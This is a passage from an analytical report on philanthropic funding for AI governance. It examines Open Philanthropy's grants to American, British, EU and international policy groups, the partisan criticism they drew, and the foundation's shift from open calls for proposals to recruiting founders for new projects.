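| Nonpartisan | RAND, IAPS, Horizon, Wilson Center, SeedAI, Carnegie, Institute for Security and Technology, CSIS | $68.7 million | 36.5% |
| Doubtful: nonpartisan by their own account, with Democratic ties | CSET, CNAS, Center for Responsible Innovation | $118.6 million | 63% |
| Openly left of center | None | None | 0% |

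The awards date from 2018 to 2025. The table leaves out gifts to RAND for biosecurity and for testing AI models, the other university and legal projects, and the Institute for Progress, whose money came from a different budget. It also leaves out whatever Americans for Responsible Innovation received for lobbying, because the amount is not public.

CSET makes up most of the doubtful row. Its founding director and several of its staff joined the Biden administration, but it also gives evidence to Republican-controlled committees, and the Republican chairman of the House committee on China spoke at one of its conferences. CNAS calls itself bipartisan, but its co-founder Michèle Flournoy held a senior Pentagon post under President Obama. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, is president of the Center for Responsible Innovation's lobbying counterpart, which nevertheless ran its advertisements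 against a Democrat in 2026.

A stricter judge could also move RAND into the doubtful row, raising that row's share to 80%, since RAND's president had worked in the Biden White House and RAND helped write Biden's order on AI. FAI's place in the right-of-center row is also open to dispute. It describes itself simply as a technology think tank, and the Hewlett and Knight foundations, which are not conservative, have also supported it. Without FAI, the right-of-center row would be empty.

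Classifying groups by their staff's private opinions would give a more lopsided result, if Muehlhauser's description of the field is accurate. But a count of recipients shows little about whom they talk to. In 2023, Politico identified four Senate offices with Horizon fellows, two Democratic and two Republican. The count also omits right-of-center projects that Open Philanthropy referred to other donors, who don't have to publish their grants. The true share for right-of-center groups is therefore probably above 0.5%, though raising it to 10% would take almost $20 million more in such grants.

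### Criticism from the right in 2026

The organization had tried something similar with its criminal justice program. Before closing that program in 2021, it gave $612,000 to the American Conservative Union, which runs the CPAC conference, for a center on criminal justice reform under Pat Nolan. A spokesperson told Fox News in 2026 that the grant was part of a program during which Congress passed the First Step Act of 2018, a bipartisan sentencing and prison reform law that Trump signed. The spokesperson did not claim that the grants led to the law.

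Fox News had asked because it was reporting criticism of the rest of the program. Open Philanthropy had given about $130 million to criminal justice reform, mostly to progressive groups, some of which later campaigned to defund the police or abolish the immigration enforcement agency. The Alliance for Safety and Justice, the largest recipient, got $11.75 million, and the National Bail Fund Network, which helped people arrested in the 2020 protests, got $404,800. Curtis Schube of the Center to Advance Security in America, an advocacy group, said the funder "quietly funds all kinds of radical projects".

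The spokesperson replied that the projects were meant to improve public safety, reduce government spending and keep families together, and that the funding had stopped in 2021. The reply is fair, and the projects did not concern AI, but they still matter to AI grantees because a Republican aide who reads about the bail fund may discount a paper on chip security that the same donors paid for. The American Conservative Union received about 0.5% of the program's money, although it was not the only conservative recipient.

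Another attack did concern AI. The New York Post reported on a study by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, that portrayed Coefficient Giving as the center of a network of AI "doomers." The study put the network's spending at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged. It claimed that over $611 million had gone to candidates, 99.8% of them Democrats, and to "dark money" groups and AI safety organizations. The blog Pixel Envy called the Post's account deceptive in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. It added that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees.

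The figures are misleading even if each is accurate. The 99.8% is a share of candidates, not of the $611 million, and it probably reflects personal political giving by Moskovitz and other donors, since a charity cannot legally give to candidates. The $5.9 billion is close to what Good Ventures alone has given to all causes, including malaria, so AI can account for only part of it. But the political giving is real, and an accurate description of it is enough to make Republicans suspicious.

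Money that reaches the right has also attracted suspicion. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accused the effective altruism movement, which many AI safety donors belong to or sympathize with, of building a fake grassroots movement to enter conservative circles. Its main target was Humans First, a populist campaign that Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon was promoting. According to The Dossier, the organizers had "harvested" views that conservatives already held and used them to promote an old regulatory agenda, under which institutions with almost no conservatives would write and enforce safety standards.

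"EA dollars" could come from many donors, so the charge does not specifically implicate Coefficient Giving. The Dossier's own account also weakens the charge, because a campaign that draws on opinions people already hold is not wholly fake. The Dossier's complaint about who would enforce the standards is more serious, and the 2025 essay does not answer it. Grants to conservative groups with their own staff and other donors partly address it. FAI now lists Coefficient Giving among its major supporters, next to conservative foundations, so anyone can judge FAI's work with that in mind. The list covers past gifts, so it does not prove any new funding since the exit grant.

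Open Philanthropy made its invitation to conservatives more explicit during this period. The 2026 copy of its call for governance proposals describes Open Philanthropy as nonpartisan and welcomes proposals "from across the political spectrum". A copy from August 2025 has no such line in the same place, so Open Philanthropy probably added it around the time of the essay and Good Ventures' change of policy. But the call also discouraged proposals for new organizations with broad aims and preferred applicants with a record of relevant work, which few conservative groups had in AI safety. In 2024 Muehlhauser had urged people who wanted to "start or expand a right-of-center policy group" to apply.

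### Leicht's case for more kinds of group

Anton Leicht, whom 80,000 Hours describes as a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks AI safety money goes to too few groups, all with the same strategy. His argument is about advocacy organizations and super PACs in general, not Coefficient Giving in particular. Carnegie has received Open Philanthropy grants for another scholar's work.

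Leicht expects employees of the leading AI companies to become rich when those companies go public, and many of them to want to spend some of their wealth on better AI policy. Only a few organizations in Washington have experienced political staff, a reputable super PAC and contacts in Congress, so most of the money would go to them. He expects this to provoke opponents and make candidates avoid the subject, as heavy spending by the industry has already done. Donors who foresee these reactions may give nothing.

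He thinks the concentration reinforces itself. When Anthropic looked for groups to support, only a few 501(c)(4) organizations had credible political staff. The ones it picked now have more money, better contacts and a longer record, which attract more donors. They also have commitments to allies, ranging from left-wing Democrats to right-wing populists, who oppose overriding state AI laws.

This is a problem for the bipartisan strategy that one cannot see by counting left and right grantees. People with opposite politics can agree to block a bill for unrelated reasons, but to pass one they must agree on its contents, which requires groups that will accept a compromise and defend the politicians who propose it. According to Leicht, a senator who cares about frontier AI but disagrees with the coalition about copyright or labor has few allies in Washington and may face hostile advertisements.

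Leicht does not blame the existing groups, which have to bet on some strategy, and he thinks they do much good work. The coalition's best reply is that it may be right to hold out, because a later bill could give up less than the Great American AI Act if public concern keeps rising. It can also argue that more groups would not necessarily produce more agreement, and that opponents of regulation would be glad to see safety advocates contradict each other before a committee. Leicht would presumably answer that a coalition with only one position has no fallback if that position fails.

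Coefficient Giving can claim to have funded real disagreement. Berger and Oehlsen list supporting experts who disagree with the funder, and with each other, as another of their three principles. The Center for AI Safety, for example, helped promote SB 1047, while FAI's Hammond first opposed it and, by Zvi's account, became roughly neutral after amendments. Open Philanthropy had funded both organizations, and it gave both exit grants.

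## Britain, the European Union and international bodies

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Open Philanthropy's longest-running AI governance grantee, began in Oxford as a program of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, and it studied humanity's long-term prospects and the catastrophes that might cut them short. Allan Dafoe led the program that became GovAI after he came from Yale.

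### From a university institute to an independent center

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended £1,620,452 (about $2 million) in general support for FHI, mostly for reserves and new hires. Part of it paid for Dafoe's program. A package worth up to £13.4 million over three years followed in 2018, covering AI, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", the study of what matters most for the long-run future. The University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* called it the largest donation in the history of the philosophy faculty.

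Open Philanthropy firmly committed only £6 million of its grant to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the start. The rest depended on hiring, which the university could stop. By the grant's last update in January 2021, Open Philanthropy had committed $12.25 million, roughly 70% of the maximum at the exchange rates of those years. The philosophy faculty had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and Oxford closed the institute in April 2024.

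Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, totaling $20.4 million. The grants also paid for doctoral students, a research scholars program and biosecurity, so the share that went to AI governance is unknown.

GovAI left the university in 2021 to become a nonprofit. Dafoe moved to the AI company DeepMind, and Ben Garfinkel took over as director. The table lists GovAI's known awards, including the 2020 grant that Open Philanthropy sent through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The 2021 date in the table is inferred from a later entry that mentions support in December of that year.

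| Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $450,000 | Visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc |
| 2021 | $2,537,600 | Building up the field |
| 2023 | $3,000,000 | General support |
| 2024 | $3,500,000 | General support, in three awards |
| January to June 2025 | $6,236,820 | General support and building up the field |
| Undated | $69,732 | A compute workshop and a research assistant |

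These awards come to $15.8 million. The true total is higher, because Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) mentions a May 2025 award without giving the amount. Most entries are as brief as Open Philanthropy's *GovAI — General Support (2024)* (2024), which records $2.5 million and says that GovAI does research and helps build a research community. GovAI received at least seven awards from November 2024 to June 2025, whereas CSET received its first five years of funding in a single award. Frequent awards let a funder respond to new needs, but they make it harder for a center to offer long contracts.

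GovAI's best-known work includes the 2023 survey of experts on safety practices and its contribution to the paper on governing computing power. Little of that work was about Britain. Its article on negligence law covered only American courts, and the companies it studies are mostly American, so although GovAI is based in Britain, its work is partly about US policy.

Several people from GovAI went into government. Markus Anderljung, who leads much of its policy research, was seconded to the British Cabinet Office. Jade Leung helped build GovAI at Oxford, went to OpenAI, and then became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Safety Institute. In 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. GovAI deserves some credit for her choice of subject, but few other officials could match her experience at OpenAI.

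### Bletchley and the British think tanks

In November 2023, Rishi Sunak's government held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or not. At the summit, Britain launched the AI Safety Institute, which tests companies' models, often before release. The institute grew out of a task force the government had set up that spring with an initial £100 million.

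Open Philanthropy's grantees played a small part in Britain's AI safety work in 2023. That September, the government's Frontier AI Taskforce named the Center for AI Safety and the testing team of the Alignment Research Center, both funded by Open Philanthropy, among its first partners. Before the AI Safety Summit in November, the government published a list of good practices for AI companies, including model testing and protection of model weights. Experts surveyed by GovAI, another grantee, had endorsed similar practices in May. The government and the experts may simply have drawn on ideas already common among AI companies and researchers.

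The largest grants to British think tanks came too late to affect the summit. In August 2024, Open Philanthropy awarded £4 million (about $5.1 million) over three years to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank on extreme risks (*The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support*). The grant also covers the think tank's work on pandemics. Open Philanthropy also promised to match whatever the think tank raised elsewhere, pound for pound, up to £3 million. If it raised the full £3 million, it would have £10 million, 70% of it from Open Philanthropy. Without the match, it would have £7 million, 57% of it from Open Philanthropy. The offer therefore doubles the value of money raised from other donors, up to the limit, but it doesn't reduce dependence on Open Philanthropy unless those donors stay after the match ends.

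Good Ventures' *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change — AI Governance Initiatives* (2024) lists a $636,000 grant in November 2024, four months after the Labour Party returned to power. Blair is a former Labour prime minister, and his institute had unusually good access to the new government. Jakob Mökander, who leads the funded work, had been a research fellow at GovAI, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Jakob Mökander*. Open Philanthropy used much the same method in Washington, where it often backed people it could learn about through its existing grantees. The institute hardly needed the money, since the foundation of Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, supports it on a far larger scale, but the grant secured attention for AI governance, one of the institute's many subjects.

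Open Philanthropy also returned to Oxford eleven months after the university closed FHI. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) records £4,251,555 (about $5.4 million) over four years for a program in technical AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. The grant pays for postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty who analyze technical questions that governments have to settle, such as how to check a company's claims about its model. Oxford can give them degrees and standing that a nonprofit cannot, and Open Philanthropy evidently thought this was worth working under university rules again.

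The summits became less useful for this agenda. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish how they would manage severe risks. At Paris in February 2025, the hosts emphasized investment and wider access to AI, and neither Britain nor the United States signed the declaration. The British institute, renamed the AI Security Institute that month, was more durable than the diplomacy because it had a budget, staff and agreements with the companies.

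### Brussels and the AI Act

The European Union wrote the first broad law on AI. The European Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI by its use, so a system that screened job applicants faced strict rules and a spam filter faced almost none. The draft barely addressed general-purpose models, which can be used for both. ChatGPT's release made this gap obvious while the European Parliament and the member states were still revising the text.

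According to the LessWrong post *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act*, people worried about catastrophic risk hoped the final negotiations would produce a law that regulated every sufficiently capable general-purpose model and did not exempt open-source models, at least from the most important rules. Weeks before the deal, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead.

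The December 2023 agreement on the EU's AI Act gave the safety advocates much of what they wanted. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, though open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, even if the model is open-source. The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's 2023 order, so at recent growth rates in training compute a developer reaches it about 20 months earlier.

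Open Philanthropy can claim little of this. The best-known campaign to bring general-purpose models into the law came from the Future of Life Institute, which had its own money and had been pressing the point in Brussels since 2021. Open Philanthropy's known grants for European policy careers came after the negotiations had ended:

- The Talos Network, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy, received $662,378 in its first award, according to Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network — General Support*. Good Ventures dates that support to July 2024 and lists two more grants totaling $1,493,840.
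- Training for Good received $461,069 for its running costs and two cohorts of a seven-month fellowship, according to Good Ventures' *Training for Good — Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship* (2025).

Talos has said that a six-month placement costs about €20,000, less than half of what Horizon paid most of its Washington fellows for six months in 2023. Hosts have included the Centre for Future Generations, The Future Society, SaferAI and the OECD's AI policy group. Open Philanthropy therefore helps provide junior staff to Brussels think tanks that it may never have funded directly.

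At least two of those hosts have raised money through Manifund, a website where donors pick projects. According to Manifund's *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, one grant paid for staff at the Centre for Future Generations to work on a set of scenarios for advanced AI, with technical evidence and numerical predictions. The center proposed to follow the scenarios with more private briefings and with versions for defense, economic policy and other fields. SaferAI used its money for general support and to hire two machine learning researchers. According to Manifund, SaferAI also contributed to the EU's code of practice while rating how well AI companies manage risk.

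The code mattered because the AI Act leaves much of the detail to it. The law requires developers to assess systemic risks but does not specify which risks, how often, or who should check the work. Independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand people and organizations took part. Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance, and Marta Ziosi of the Oxford Martin initiative was a vice-chair of the group on assessing risk. Christoph Winter of the Institute for Law & AI advised on the legal side of the same chapter.

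The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is probably the strongest case of influence by Open Philanthropy's grantees outside the United States. Its final chapter on safety and security asks developers to set out in advance which levels of risk they will not accept, and in many cases to bring in outside evaluators, much as the experts in GovAI's survey had recommended. Vice-chairs could shape the wording, although they had to answer comments from companies and governments. Ziosi's role cannot be credited to Oxford's large grant, which was awarded only in March 2025, when drafting was well advanced. GovAI's general support is a more plausible contributor, since it funded an institution whose staff had time for months of unpaid or poorly paid drafting.

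Meta refused to sign the code. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter, the part that concerns Open Philanthropy most.

### Geneva, Beijing and Canberra

Good Ventures records $1,461,194 over two years for the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank that promotes international cooperation on the most advanced AI. The institute is based in Geneva, as are many UN agencies, and it advises diplomats whose governments often have no specialist on the subject. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments. Neither can impose rules on companies or states. Their main use is to give countries without AI companies some of the information that the American, British and Chinese governments already have.

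Open Philanthropy also gave €720,000 (about $770,000) to Longview Philanthropy, a London adviser to donors, for a project with the OECD. The OECD's members, mostly rich democracies, often copy its recommendations into national policy. Open Philanthropy describes the aim as developing policies that could reduce "existential risks" from AI. Intergovernmental bodies rarely use such language, so getting the OECD to work on the question was an achievement, whatever came of the policies.

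Open Philanthropy made two smaller grants to the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking research group. *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales — AI Policy Work* lists $110,000 for research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America. The other grant was $212,510 for AI Risk Explorer, a website that collects information on risk scenarios for officials and researchers.

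The Safe AI Forum organizes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which senior Chinese and Western scientists meet in private and then issue a joint statement. Participants have included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The first meeting took place near Oxford in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Later meetings were in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called on governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies.

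Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $1,167,513 to the forum for its "work on AI policy". The stated purpose doesn't show how much went to the dialogues. Their rationale is similar to that of the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Scientists can speak more freely than diplomats, and some advise their governments. Beijing allows the Chinese participants to attend, so their signatures may show what the government tolerates more than what it will do. The statements also cannot be enforced. But a dialogue costs little, and if a government later wants an agreement, some people on the other side will already share some of its vocabulary.

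Open Philanthropy was meanwhile paying for advice on enforcing chip controls against China. The two efforts can be compatible, since Danzig had urged the United States to help its rivals control their systems while staying ahead of them. But a Chinese scientist who looked up Open Philanthropy could reasonably ask which effort it cared about more.

In Australia, Good Ancestors received two grants over two years for what Open Philanthropy describes as advocacy for policy measures. The group campaigned for an Australian AI safety institute, which the government announced in November 2025. The government was already under some pressure to create one, because it had signed a statement at Seoul in favor of a network of such institutes. Good Ancestors therefore probably influenced the timing of the decision more than the decision itself. For $580,236, that would still compare well with many larger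 grants in Washington.

### What makes grants abroad harder

A US private foundation can give money to an American public charity with little paperwork. A foreign group usually lacks that status in American law, so the foundation must either get expert advice that the group is equivalent to a public charity, based on its documents and sources of income, or exercise "expenditure responsibility". The second option means investigating the group beforehand, signing an agreement on how it may use the money, collecting yearly reports and telling the IRS about the grant. The 2026 copy of the call for governance proposals is open to applicants from any country, but Open Philanthropy warns there that grants to non-US charities may need extra due diligence.

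Much of this work takes about as long for a small grant as for a large one. If the checks cost $10,000, they would add 9% to the cost of the Observatorio's $110,000 grant but only 0.2% to that of Oxford's $5.4 million. An intermediary can reduce the burden. GovAI's 2020 grant and a small one for the Oxford Martin initiative went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity that exists largely to spare university researchers such administration.

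Grants made under expenditure responsibility require an agreement that forbids using the money to lobby, including on foreign laws. A Brussels think tank that Good Ventures funded this way could comment on the European Commission's guidelines but could not use the money to press members of the European Parliament on an amendment.

Since 2017, foreign nonprofits have needed a registered office or a Chinese partner to operate in China, where the police supervise them. This gives the authorities a say in whether a dialogue in Beijing or Shanghai takes place. European rules are looser. A directive that the European Commission proposed in December 2023 would require groups to register if they lobby on behalf of foreign governments, but a private foundation is not a government.

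Suspicion of American money may be a greater obstacle than the law. Before Bletchley, British critics complained that Americans with money and a particular fear of AI had captured Sunak's attention. In Brussels, where most lobbying on technology already comes from American companies, an official may not care much that Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. Talos has said that institutional constraints prevent its existing funders from paying for placements in government, which is partly why it has sought other donors. Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) records a grant of $129,000 that July, also from an American funder.

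The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports €13.6 million awarded since 2020 to public interest groups in 27 countries. These groups mostly work on accountability and fairness, which Open Philanthropy leaves to others. An AI safety group in Brussels that wants to avoid American donors therefore has few local ones to turn to.

### Whether the United States should have come first

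The table compares the known awards for AI policy work outside the United States with those to the 12 American policy organizations counted earlier. It omits the $20.4 million for FHI, because only part of it concerned AI, and $2,320,000 for Global Shield, because this advocacy group covers all global catastrophic risks and Open Philanthropy does not state where it is based.

| Where | Main recipients | Known awards |
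|---|---|---|
| Britain | GovAI, Oxford, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Tony Blair Institute | $27.7 million |
| European Union | Talos Network, Training for Good | $2.6 million |
| Elsewhere and international | Hebrew University, Simon Institute, Safe AI Forum, OECD project, Good Ancestors, Observatorio | $7.0 million |
| All outside the United States | | $37.3 million |
| United States | 12 policy organizations | $188.3 million |

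Recipients in the United States received about five times as much as those covered in this section. More than half of the American total went to CSET, whose awards ended in 2021. Since 2022, American recipients have received roughly $85 million, about two and a half times the roughly $34 million awarded to those covered here.

The best argument for this emphasis on the United States is that it has most of the leading developers, designs nearly all of the chips they use, and has persuaded allies to follow its export controls. A US rule can stop a company from training a model at all. European rules apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so they may not cover one that a company uses only internally in California. A company can also delay a model's European release or skip it. Muehlhauser worried in 2020 that regulation would push development elsewhere, and that concern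 is stronger for a rule that applies only in Europe.

The opposing argument, in favor of funding work in Europe, starts from what governments did. Congress passed no general law on frontier AI, and the 2023 executive order was revoked. The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and Britain built a testing institute that the United States then copied. Europe's safety field was also much smaller, so a few trained people could matter more there. Nobody could have been sure of all this in 2021, but the Commission had published its draft law by then, and a funder that expected regulation somewhere had good reason to consider work in Brussels.

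Each extra dollar usually does less than the one before, so importance alone cannot settle how to divide the money. If every doubling of spending in a place adds the same amount of influence there, a funder does best by dividing its money in proportion to the value of influence in each place. By that rule, the five-to-one spending ratio between the United States and everywhere else is easy to defend. The 72-to-one ratio between the United States and the EU is harder to defend, because hardly anyone would say that influence in Washington is worth 72 times as much as influence in Brussels.

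That figure exaggerates the neglect. GovAI and the Institute for Law & AI worked on the European code with general support that the table counts elsewhere or not at all. The rule should also include what other donors spend. But the ratio would still be about 19 to one if the EU had received $10 million. A shortage of people the funder trusted may explain some of the gap, as Muehlhauser said it did for conservative groups, and the Talos grants were a sensible way to reduce that shortage. They would have been more useful two years earlier, when the law could still be amended.

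Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* lists Muehlhauser as one of the fund's two managing directors. Watney is now responsible for American policy, so Muehlhauser, a senior advocate for foreign grants, has more time for them.

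## Open calls for proposals and the move to chosen projects, 2024 to 2026

Until 2024, Open Philanthropy's staff mostly found their policy grantees themselves, often through people they already funded. On 17 July 2024 Julian Hazell, a grantmaker on Muehlhauser's team, published an open call for proposals, *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* (2024). Academics, nonprofits, companies and individuals could apply, and there was no deadline.

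Open Philanthropy explained the call only by saying that it wanted to improve humanity's odds of getting through the risks of AI. But there were also practical reasons to look more widely. Many promising policies still needed detailed work, as Muehlhauser had said of his own twelve ideas, and a small staff could not know everyone able to do it. The call also produced proposals that Open Philanthropy could show to other donors it advised.

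Open Philanthropy said in a footnote to the call that those donors did not act on most of its recommendations, but that together they would probably give more than $50 million to the field in 2024. Applicants who let Open Philanthropy share their papers were therefore much more likely to get money from someone. Open Philanthropy also estimated in the footnote that all philanthropy against catastrophic AI risk came to under $200 million a year. That was probably too low, since Open Philanthropy alone committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024.

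### What the call covered

Open Philanthropy listed six subject areas:

- *Technical AI governance*, such as compute governance, tests of models and ways for a company to prove something without revealing private data.
- *Policy development*, meaning government proposals worked out in detail.
- *Frontier company policy*, such as outside audits or a promise to stop at a stated level of danger.
- *International AI governance*, including cooperation between the main states.
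- *Law*, from liability to the drafting of rules.
- *Strategic analysis and threat modeling*, which covers how AI might cause a catastrophe and how soon.

Applicants could propose a research project, a training or mentorship program, general support for an existing organization, or another kind of project, such as a conference or a database of AI incidents. General support was the hardest to get. An organization had to show a record of success, sound finances and future plans close to what it had already done well. 501(c)(4) organizations could also receive general support, so the call was open to groups that lobby.

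Open Philanthropy excluded governance work without major relevance to global catastrophes, which ruled out most research on bias or privacy. It sent people who wanted money for a degree or a career change to a separate program.

For a first grant, the staff usually preferred to give $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. They would then consider a renewal, perhaps a larger one. They thought other funders should pay for anything under $200,000 a year, though applicants whom those funders had rejected could still apply. None of the three small grants that CNAS received in 2020 and 2021, before its $5.1 million award, would have reached that minimum. For smaller sums, Open Philanthropy suggested the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

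The staff also discouraged proposals for new organizations with several broad aims. They thought a new group should start with one focused mission, become good at it and expand gradually. A new entity was acceptable if it would house a single well-defined project. The rule was cautious for a funder that had helped launch CSET with $55 million and Horizon with almost $3 million, but in those cases the staff had known the founders and spent months on the decision, which they could not do for every applicant.

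### From a one-hour form to a grant

| Stage | Applicant's work | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest (EOI) | About one hour | Within three weeks, usually one |
| Full proposal | Two to six hours | Within three weeks, usually sooner |
| Investigation | Talks with a grantmaker and a final budget | No stated limit |

An applicant who already had a plan could expect to spend three to seven hours and wait up to six weeks before an investigation began. Open Philanthropy intended to answer every expression of interest but usually not to explain a rejection. It told previous grantees to write to the person who had handled their last grant, who might send them to the form.

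### A $400,000 project under the criteria

A hypothetical application shows how the published criteria work. Suppose an engineer who has left a chip company and a policy researcher at a university lab ask for $400,000 over two years to study whether a government could check an AI chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. The subject qualifies because compute governance was on the call's list.

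The applicants need a theory of change that connects a timing experiment to a lower risk of catastrophe. They might argue that the check would make smuggling harder, so governments would know who has large clusters and could apply safety rules to those clusters. If their argument stops at smuggling, Open Philanthropy may reject the proposal as a trade enforcement project that has too little to do with catastrophe. The proposal could also fail because no chipmaker or official wants the result.

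*Track record.* The engineer has built security software, but neither applicant has led a research project. Open Philanthropy preferred leaders who had, but made exceptions for promising projects with clear limits, especially if the applicants named expert advisers. Someone who has broken into secure chips would be a good adviser here. The university lab also helps, because the staff preferred projects backed by an established institution.

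The staff looked for strategic judgment, which meant explaining one's reasoning openly and paying attention to how much each consideration matters. For example, a promise to end chip smuggling would count against a pair of applicants. They would do better to propose a six-month trial in 20 data centers and say they would stop if the location check failed for more than 5% of chips that are where their owners say they are.

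Open Philanthropy mainly assessed these first three criteria at the EOI stage, so a weak answer on any of them could end the application after an hour's work. It examined the other criteria more closely in the full proposal.

*Project risks.* A smuggler might extract the chip's secret key, as researchers did with server processors in 2025. Even if the check worked, it might do harm by making China less willing to trust chips to verify a later agreement. The staff did not want a list of every possible risk. Applicants who discussed late deliveries but left out the stolen key would show that they could not tell large risks from small ones.

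*Cost-effectiveness.* If the check has a 50% chance of working, a 30% chance of adoption once it works, and a 20% chance of mattering once adopted, the project has a 3% chance of success. At $400,000, that is about $13 million per success, which is cheap if success would keep a reckless developer from assembling a secret cluster. A proposal with this budget can still fail on its details, for example if it allots $100,000 for chips that the team could rent for $25,000. The staff also counted the time a project would take from other people, such as the chipmaker's engineers.

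The request comes to exactly $200,000 a year. If the pair spread the same money over three years, it would come to about $133,000 a year, and Open Philanthropy would expect them to ask a smaller funder first. They could also have applied to Longview Philanthropy, whose *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for this kind of technology, including location checks. That call has closed.

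### Many applications, but not the ones the staff wanted

By 16 October 2024, three months after the call opened, applications had overwhelmed Open Philanthropy's staff. The organization wrote that it was "thrilled" by how many were strong. It kept the call open but raised the standard, warning that it would now reject some proposals it would previously have taken further.

Open Philanthropy did not give the number of applications or awards on the call's page, and its grants database had no field showing which grants came from the call, so outsiders cannot work out the success rate or the total spent. Coefficient Giving disclosed more about a 2026 call for groups that help people into high-impact careers. It awarded about $13 million to 28 organizations, or roughly $464,000 each, according to its newsletter. For technical research, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* announced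 in advance that about $40 million was available over five months.

The governance call listed examples of work it "could fund", including eight training programs. At least five of these belonged to organizations that Open Philanthropy had already funded: the Wilson Center, GovAI, Horizon, IAPS and Talos. The list helped applicants see what the staff liked, but it is not evidence of what newcomers received.

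On 1 December 2025, in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Muehlhauser wrote that funders did not get promising applications for "most desirable activities". This may be consistent with the delight of the year before, since funders can receive many good proposals for research papers and none for a service that helps rival governments calm a crisis. The gaps he listed included policy work in neglected countries, incident reporting and technology to verify treaties. He also wanted better *model specifications*, the documents that set out how a developer's model should behave, and software to protect model weights.

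Muehlhauser called the remedy *active grantmaking*. Staff work out what organization would fill a gap, then search for a founder and persuade that person to take the money, adjusting the plan to the founder's strengths and views. He contrasted this with passive grantmaking, in which staff investigate renewals and incoming applications.

Coefficient Giving closed the governance call on 25 January 2026, after a little over 18 months. It said it was moving staff time from the call to finding and filling critical gaps itself. It expected to give more to AI governance in 2026 and thought it would probably open other governance calls, but had not decided when.

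Muehlhauser confirmed in May, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that the call had to close to make this shift, though he would have liked to do both. He also said that creating a grantee takes "far more staff capacity per dollar moved" than handling applications. The slower method can still make sense if staff time is scarcer than money, because the relevant measure is then the good done per hour of work. For example, if a week of staff time moves $2 million through applications or $500,000 through headhunting, the headhunted projects have to do more than four times as much good per dollar to justify the change. Muehlhauser reported "strong success" with headhunted projects so far but did not name them, so outsiders cannot test that claim.

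### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind*, a call seeking founders for ambitious AI safety initiatives, including the kind of new organization that the governance call had discouraged. The terms of Project Tailwind are in Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| | AI governance call | Project Tailwind |
|---|---|---|
| Open | July 2024 to January 2026 | Since September 2026 |
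| Usual size | $200,000 to $2 million a year, for one or two years | *Pre-seed*: $200,000 to $2 million over 9 to 18 months |
| | | *Seed*: $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months |
| | | *Scale*: $20 million to $200 million or more |
| New organizations | Only for one focused project | The main purpose |
| Replies | Planned for every applicant | Not promised |

Pre-seed money lets someone test an idea and build a team, even before the organization legally exists. Seed money pays for the launch, and a founder whose idea goes well can apply for it after three months. Coefficient Giving will also consider for-profit companies if they are public benefit corporations, whose charters state a social purpose. It encourages high salaries. It also advises people with an idea to talk to existing groups first, since some ideas work better as a new team inside one of them. Software filters out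 submissions that seem AI-written or have no direct connection to catastrophic risk.

Coefficient Giving has not set aside a share for governance. The blog Astral Codex Ten described the call as being for technical AI safety "or the surrounding infrastructure". But most of the models for that infrastructure in Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* are governance institutions: certification authorities and accident investigators in aviation, regulators of drug trials in medicine, and independent auditors in finance. Muehlhauser's 2020 definition of governance included company practices, so it covers independent auditors of AI companies. He had put more auditors on his list of needed projects that May, along with a credible scorecard for AI companies.

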